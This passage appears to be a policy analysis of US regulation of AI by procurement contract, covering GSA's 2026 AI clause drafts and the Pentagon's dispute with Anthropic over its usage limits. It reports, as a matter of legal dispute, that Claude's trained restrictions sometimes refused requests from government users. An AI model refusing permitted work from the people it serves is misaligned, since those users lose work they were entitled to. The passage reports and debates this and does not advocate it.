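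A model's score on a neutrality test can depend heavily on the choice of topics and judge. Suppose a model writes equally good essays for both sides of any dispute about values, but adds a correction whenever one side rests on a false claim. An agency tests it on ten pairs of prompts, eight about values and two in which one side rests on a false claim. A judge who counts every correction as unequal treatment gives the model 80%. If the agency instead used four pairs about values and six involving a false claim, the same judge would give it 40%. A second judge, who considers the corrections fair, would give it 100% on both sets. If the contract required 75%, the same model would pass three of these four tests and fail one.

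An agency could make a neutrality test fairer by publishing its topics and grading instructions, but vendors could then train their models to pass it. This gives the government a reason to keep its tests secret.

### GSA's drafts of March and June 2026

GSA had to turn these ideas into contract language. Alston & Bird notes that GSA intended its clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, for governmentwide contracts such as the Federal Supply Schedule, a catalog of pre-negotiated deals that agencies order from.

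GSA released the first draft of *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on March 6. Most of it concerns who owns the government's data and who may see it. Near the end, the draft required vendors to make "commercial efforts" to follow the Unbiased AI Principles, which it copied almost word for word from the order, including the reference to DEI. Vendors also had to implement future OMB directives on AI "to the maximum extent possible" if the government asked, so they would have been agreeing to standards before those standards were written.

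The government could test the deployed system at any time with its own benchmarks, without having to reveal its methods. Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) notes that contractors would have known little about the standards agencies used to judge their systems, yet could have lost the contract for not meeting them.

The March draft also gave the government a license to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose", a term close to the Pentagon's "any lawful use". Under that license, the system was not allowed to refuse requests on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies", though GSA added that this did not require retraining. The ban on refusals was in tension with the neutrality duty, because one of the simplest ways to keep a model from taking sides is to stop it from endorsing candidates, which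 is a discretionary policy.

GSA published a revised draft on June 17 and took comments until August 3. The draft removed the reference to DEI, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), but kept the neutrality duty. The duty became stricter in one respect because GSA deleted the words "commercial efforts," as Jenner & Block observed.

Vendors gained more protection against the penalties. The government now had to disclose its benchmarks if it relied on them to take action against a vendor for bias. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) adds that the government had to give vendors written notice and a chance to fix the problem before terminating a contract for cause. GSA also dropped the "any lawful Government purpose" license and, apparently, the ban on refusals with it.

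### What vendors and civil liberties groups objected to

The companies had said little when the President signed the order in July 2025. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it was waiting for detailed guidance but thought ChatGPT already complied. xAI praised the President's AI announcements in general. Microsoft declined to comment, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and Palantir did not respond. The order had not yet cost them anything, and a public objection would have put them in a political fight with a large customer.

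Companies spoke more openly once GSA proposed specific duties. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that the June draft drew more than 75 comments. Palantir, which sells software that runs other companies' models, asked GSA to withdraw the rule. It argued that GSA had no independent authority to issue a government-wide rule, and that it was "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for everything a third party's "probabilistic" system does. Microsoft shared the concern about models from third parties and open-source developers.

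Nvidia worried about open-weight models, which anyone can download. GSA's June draft required contractors to pass the duties down the whole supply chain, including to developers. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) noted in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that these developers might have no part in the main contract. Nvidia replied that a developer who publishes a model and never sees government data can't safeguard that data. It wanted obligations to "follow the data, not the model's authorship".

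Having a contract duty follow the data works well for data security but less well for neutrality. The developer's training has a large effect on how a model answers political questions, whether or not the developer receives the agency's files. If the neutrality duty follows the data, it may fall on a reseller that can adjust little beyond the system prompt. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a group of federal contractors, wrote in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that contractors in such roles "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality".

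Other trade groups objected to the principles or to how agencies would test for them. BSA, which represents software companies, said the principles were infeasible to implement. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026) feared that agencies could use undisclosed tests to end contracts arbitrarily. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, was more positive about the June changes, including the narrower license, but wanted a phased timeline and lighter compliance burdens.

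EFF, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Upturn named the Unbiased AI Principles as a key concern in a joint letter. These organizations feared political misuse, while most of the companies' complaints were about cost and control. Both the organizations and the companies had reason to want the neutrality duty removed.

### The clause that took effect in October

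GSA issued the clause in late September as a class deviation, which let contracting officers use it immediately and made it mandatory on October 19, with formal rulemaking to follow. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), GSA had removed the ban on encoding "partisan or ideological judgments" and most mentions of the Unbiased AI Principles. Vendors must now use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to answer factual questions and to prioritize "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". They must also make it acknowledge uncertainty, a duty GSA kept from the order's truth-seeking principle.

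| Term | March draft | June draft | Clause in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | Required, with DEI named | Required, without the DEI reference | Removed as a general duty |
| Refusals based on vendor policy | Banned | Ban apparently dropped | No ban apparent |
| Government's own tests | Methods secret | Methods revealed if used against the vendor | Still allowed, including for "unsolicited ideological content" |
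| Suspension of use | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Vendor's share of decommissioning costs | All reasonable costs | Capped at a percentage set by the contracting officer | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The final clause does not seem to restore the ban on refusals. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) lists many changes to the final text but does not mention such a ban. The clause overrides any vendor policy that conflicts with it, so a vendor couldn't cite its terms of service to block a government test. But without a rule against refusals, the clause doesn't override an ordinary usage policy, such as a ban on writing campaign material, because the two don't conflict.

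GSA also narrowed who has to comply. The clause covers purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data, and excludes tools that a contractor uses only internally. Contractors must pass it down only to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or operate such a model and handle government data. GSA largely accepted Nvidia's argument here. As a result, the duty to "train" a model for accuracy may not bind the company that trained it, if that company only published the model or sold a copy.

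Jessica Tillipman, who directs government procurement law studies at George Washington University, greeted the removal of the principles with "Hallelujah", according to *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026). She said the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was "both technically and contractually". She also noted that GSA's options were limited because the order still tells agencies to buy only models that follow the principles. An agency ordering through GSA may therefore have to add its own neutrality term, as the Energy Department did.

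The clause still requires vendors to hand over, on request, documents and testing methods related to the Unbiased AI Principles, although it no longer lists those principles. It also still allows the government to test for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, supports testing for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means, and she worries that officials could use the label for any content they dislike.

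Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT thinks an official could still read the accuracy duty broadly to pressure a vendor, but sees "less opportunity for political weaponization" than in the earlier drafts. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology trade group, also sees many improvements but says parts of the clause could still keep companies out of the federal market.

Anex-Ries is right that the clause is now less open to abuse, since an official who wants to punish a vendor for slanted answers can no longer cite a neutrality promise. But the right to test for ideology matters mainly because the government can also suspend use of a model at any time, and the June draft's wording about fixing performance problems is gone. An official who dislikes a test result can stop using the model without showing that the vendor broke a promise.

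### What a vendor risks

The vendor must tell the government within seven days of identifying a material change to the model if the change materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes answers less truthful. It has 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause. Because the seven days start only when the vendor notices the change, the agency may learn of it after its staff have already been using the altered model, as Zava (2026) points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*.

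For a planned replacement, the vendor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency try the new model alongside the old one for at least 30 days, or 15 for a minor version, so that the agency has time to repeat its bias tests. If another company controls the retirement date, the vendor only has to pass on the news within five business days and do its best to arrange early access.

If the agency terminates the contract for cause, the vendor may have to pay for taking the model out of service, up to 25% of the value of the affected order. On a $4 million order, the limit is $1 million, so if removal costs $1.5 million, the agency covers at least $500,000. Under the March draft, the vendor could have owed the whole $1.5 million.

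The cap depends on the price of the order, so this penalty would be almost nothing under the promotional deals that AI companies offered in 2025. On a $1 order, the vendor would owe at most 25 cents. Losing the customer and having a termination on its record when it bids for other work would hurt it far more.

The cap doesn't limit liability under the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly submits a false claim for federal money owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. If a court treated the full price of the $4 million order as the loss, the company would owe $12 million before penalties. Private whistleblowers can bring these cases and keep part of the money, so a company can be sued even if the agency doesn't want to pursue the case.

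OMB's instruction to label the M-26-04 requirements as material to payment is only of limited help in False Claims Act cases. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that such a label doesn't settle whether a requirement is material. If an agency knows about a violation and keeps paying, that is strong evidence that the requirement isn't material.

A whistleblower would also have to show that the vendor knew its claim was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. A few slanted answers wouldn't prove that, especially when the vendor promised only reasonable efforts and experts disagree about what counts as slanted. False statements in the vendor's paperwork are a more likely basis for liability. If a company ran ten bias evaluations, failed three and told the agency that the other seven were its complete results, a court could find that statement false without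 having to define neutrality.

No agency is publicly known to have rejected a model or ended a contract because the model failed the Unbiased AI Principles. By early December 2026, the GSA clause had been mandatory for less than seven weeks, and there would be no public record if a vendor quietly changed its product after a bad test result. The Pentagon broke with Anthropic over limits on how the military could use the company's model, not over political bias.

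The closest episode predates all of these contract terms. Wired reported in August 2025 that GSA had dropped a planned deal with xAI after Grok praised Hitler, and that the White House then told GSA to bring Grok back. xAI got its 42-cent contract the next month.

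## Whether contracts can take the place of a statute

Regulation by contract means setting rules for a technology through agreements with individual vendors instead of through statutes or public regulations. Its hardest test so far is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over how the military may use the company's model.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to help it adopt AI. Defense and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Their terms were looser than an ordinary customer's and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI picks a target and launches the strike itself. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on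 Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the military used the model.

In the fall of 2025, while discussing a new deployment with Anthropic, the Pentagon told the company to replace its own restrictions with "any lawful use." On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put that term into all its contracts for AI services within 180 days. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that Congress had written surveillance law without AI in mind. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

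On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security, which allows agencies to exclude it from their systems and contracts. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation on social media. He added that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic.

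Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, relying on two statutes. The next day, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic had to sue in two courts, because Congress sends challenges under one of the statutes directly to the D.C. Circuit.

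In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on August 27, 2026. The statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin held that it is aimed at covert acts, not at a company that openly insists on contract terms. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. In his memo, Michael cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for distrusting it, and nothing in the record mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute had become public. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

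Under *Umbehr*, courts give the government more latitude when it acts as a buyer. Judge Lin held that officials had gone far beyond ending a contract and were using the government's sovereign power, though she thought Anthropic would win under the buyer's standard too. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation, 2–1, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a person can manipulate a product without a bad motive. He noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two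 sides had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a current overseas operation, which left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed.

Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company. But he found that the refused contract term, not the advocacy, caused the exclusion. In a passage reprinted by Reason, he pointed out that the Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published an essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons, and acted only after the talks failed.

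The wording of the statutes explains part of the disagreement, since "any person" is broader than "an adversary", but not why the judges drew opposite conclusions about motive from the same week of events. Katsas's timeline is good evidence that the refusal triggered the Pentagon's decision. But Lin relied on the government's statement in a filing that the Pentagon would have worried about tampering whatever its contract rights were, which suggests that signing would not have been enough. The D.C. case concerned only the exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain. Lin also had to rule on the President's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on outside business, which are much harder to defend as purchasing decisions.

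The judges also differed on how far to trust the Pentagon's account of the danger. The D.C. Circuit deferred to the Pentagon on national security. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic can't reach or change a model once the military has deployed it. She attributed the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to the agency's use of the ordinary commercial version, a problem Anthropic had worked to fix.

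Judge Karen Henderson dissented in the D.C. case. *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* (Whitford, 2026) reports that she had used the phrase "spectacular overreach" to describe the Pentagon's action at the May hearing. She concluded that the 2018 Act didn't authorize the exclusion, so she didn't need to decide the free speech claim. In her view, Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who subvert systems through deception. The technology trade association CCIA had supported Anthropic in court. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) highlights Henderson's warning that, under the majority's definition, any contractor that can and will enforce a limit the Pentagon considers unreasonable becomes a supply chain risk.

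Her warning matters here because the argument for regulating by contract assumes that a vendor can refuse a term and lose only the sale. Under the majority's reading, the agency can also exclude a vendor that refuses from the products other contractors supply to the agency. The Act gives this power to agency heads generally, not only to the Pentagon. But it requires a written finding that exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available. A dispute over whether a benefits chatbot is neutral should not meet that standard.

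On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the panel relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own statements point to a narrower purpose. The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings for the executive. Until the court acts, the second designation is enough to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

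### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Hegseth's post. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) explains that OpenAI accepted "any lawful use" and tied the contested uses to existing law and Pentagon policy. Users organized a boycott, and hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. On March 2, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted an amendment stating that, consistent with applicable laws, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons". OpenAI also said that the National Security Agency and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement.

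Anthropic and OpenAI wanted similar limits but differed mainly on who would interpret them. Anthropic wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce, while OpenAI's limits refer to laws and policies that the Pentagon interprets.

The word "intentionally" gives the Pentagon more latitude. If an analyst asked the model to summarize intercepted foreign messages, and the summary included a detailed profile of an American who appears in them, the Pentagon could reply that it meant to study foreigners. Unless an unpublished part of the contract defines domestic surveillance, OpenAI would struggle to prove a violation.

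OpenAI's stronger protection is technical. It runs the model in the cloud, controls access, and can update the filters that check how the Pentagon uses the model. In a second article, *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?*, Tillipman (2026) observes that this control may restrict the Pentagon more in practice than the written limits Anthropic wanted. If so, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, which had no technical means of enforcing its two limits, but signed with OpenAI, which may have the means to enforce its own.

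Nobody outside the deal knows which side would prevail if OpenAI's filters blocked a lawful request. In a January memo, Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military applications. Altman told employees he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted.

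### Arguments for and against regulation by contract

Tillipman considers contracts the wrong place to settle questions about surveillance and autonomous weapons. Contracts bind only the parties, so the limits OpenAI negotiated don't apply when the Pentagon uses another company's model. The public sees only what the parties choose to publish. Terms can also change quickly. OpenAI announced new surveillance language within days of signing.

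Enforcement also tends to come too late. A vendor that thinks the government has broken an ordinary federal contract must usually keep working and claim money afterward. Anthropic's 2025 agreement was an "other transaction", which falls outside the FAR and provides even that process only if the parties wrote it in. A vendor with termination rights can withdraw its model, but by then the government has already used it in the way the vendor objects to. The government may also prevent withdrawal. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude until it had a replacement.

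One argument for contracts is that they are faster than legislation. Hegseth gave his department 180 days, and GSA took about seven months to go from first draft to mandatory clause, while Congress has still not passed a general law on how AI models must behave. Negotiation also draws on what the developer knows. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from understanding the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Legislators would have trouble writing that kind of detail into a statute before the next model replaced the current one.

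Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, defends the elected government's freedom to choose its suppliers. He points out that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military a fighter jet and then decide which missions it may fly. He would also want a future president to be able to drop xAI if it refused to support civil rights enforcement. He opposes the designation because he thinks Anthropic may keep its limits and the Pentagon may buy elsewhere, but neither may force the other.

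Rozenshtein doesn't think contracts can replace legislation. If Anthropic keeps its restrictions, the Pentagon can get an unrestricted model from another company, so a company's refusal protects nobody from surveillance. Only a statute would still apply if the supplier or president changed.

This last argument is hard to answer, because a contract can't bind people who haven't signed it. Secrecy and haste are easier to avoid. GSA came fairly close to ordinary rulemaking when it published drafts of its clause and revised them after comments. Hegseth, however, imposed "any lawful use" by memo, and Anthropic and OpenAI then each had to bargain over it separately.

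### The contractor anti-discrimination rules

Presidents used purchasing to make social policy long before the government bought AI. In 1941, when no federal law barred private employers from discriminating, President Roosevelt ordered agencies to put a nondiscrimination clause in defense contracts. President Kennedy added a duty of "affirmative action" in 1961. Congress did not ban employment discrimination by most larger private employers until 1964, 23 years after Roosevelt's order. President Johnson strengthened enforcement of the contract requirements in 1965 with Executive Order 11246. The legal scholar Christopher McCrudden draws on this history in *Buying Social Justice* (2007), which defends the use of public purchasing to promote equality.

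There is evidence that the contractor rules changed what employers did. Conrad Miller's *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017) found that the Black share of a workplace's employees had risen by an average of 0.8 percentage points five years after the workplace became subject to the rules. The share kept growing at a similar pace after the workplace no longer had to comply. An AI developer that built a better testing program for a federal contract might likewise keep it after the contract ended, though a company can drop a test more easily than it can replace its workforce.

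President Trump revoked Executive Order 11246 on January 21, 2025, his second day back in office, ending most of a system that had lasted almost sixty years. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 stayed in force because only Congress can repeal it.

### What Congress has done

In July 2025, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to the heads of major AI companies urging them to resist the order on "woke AI", which he considered unconstitutional. Two bills from other senators would have used the government's purchasing power, but neither became law. In November 2023, Senators Jerry Moran, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed making agencies apply the government's voluntary AI risk management framework, including when they buy AI. In June 2024, Senators Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, introduced the PREPARED for AI Act, which would have made agencies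 assess an AI system's risks before buying it and write safeguards into the contract.

Congress has done more through the annual defense authorization acts, but mostly on reporting and security. The act for 2025 requires the Pentagon to report regularly on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The act for 2026, signed in December 2025, requires it to develop security requirements for AI contractors. Neither provision settles the questions Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over. In March 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would write into law limits similar to Anthropic's two restrictions.

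These bills suggest that the objection to regulation by contract is to acting without Congress, rather than to using purchasing to set standards. Moran, Warner, Peters and Tillis all wanted to set standards for AI through what agencies buy, but with the approval of Congress.

### Safety standards as a condition of sale

The government could use the same method to make AI safer. Tillipman thinks the more serious failure is that federal agencies don't secure enough transparency, audit rights and safeguards when they buy AI through commercial channels. Rozenshtein suggests that Congress could specify what companies must build into the systems they sell to the government, and require more public reporting on military AI.

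Agencies already have some of what they would need. OMB's memo M-26-04 directs them to request a model, system or data card, and the GSA clause lets the government run its own safety tests. A stronger clause could require an outside audit before delivery, or a published safety framework, which is a company's plan for detecting and responding to dangerous capabilities in its models. An audit requirement is also easier to write into a contract than a neutrality requirement, because there is less room to dispute whether the vendor complied.

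Such a clause would not bind a developer that forgoes federal sales, and how many developers would forgo them depends on what they stand to lose. Anthropic told the California court that the Pentagon's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Much of that threat came from Hegseth's attempt to stop military contractors from doing any business with the company, which the government later conceded was unlawful. The pressure the government can lawfully apply is weaker, and it loses even that when it excludes a company, since the Pentagon can't write safety terms into a contract it has canceled.

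A contract condition may also miss models that a developer never sells. Suppose a company trains a powerful model, uses it only for its own research, and sells the government a smaller one. A clause covering the delivered product would require tests of only the smaller model, even if the larger one is more dangerous. The government could demand a safety framework that covers the whole company, but that would set conditions on things it isn't buying, where the President's procurement power is weakest. Congress could instead pass a statute covering any model above a certain size, whoever uses it. In 2026, Anthropic briefed senior officials on its Mythos model before making it available outside the company, but it did so voluntarily.

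Finally, the people who write the contracts have to want safety terms. Hegseth told the Pentagon in a January memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and he used the department's buying power to remove a vendor's safety limits. A later secretary could reverse that policy with another memo, and that secretary's successor could restore it.
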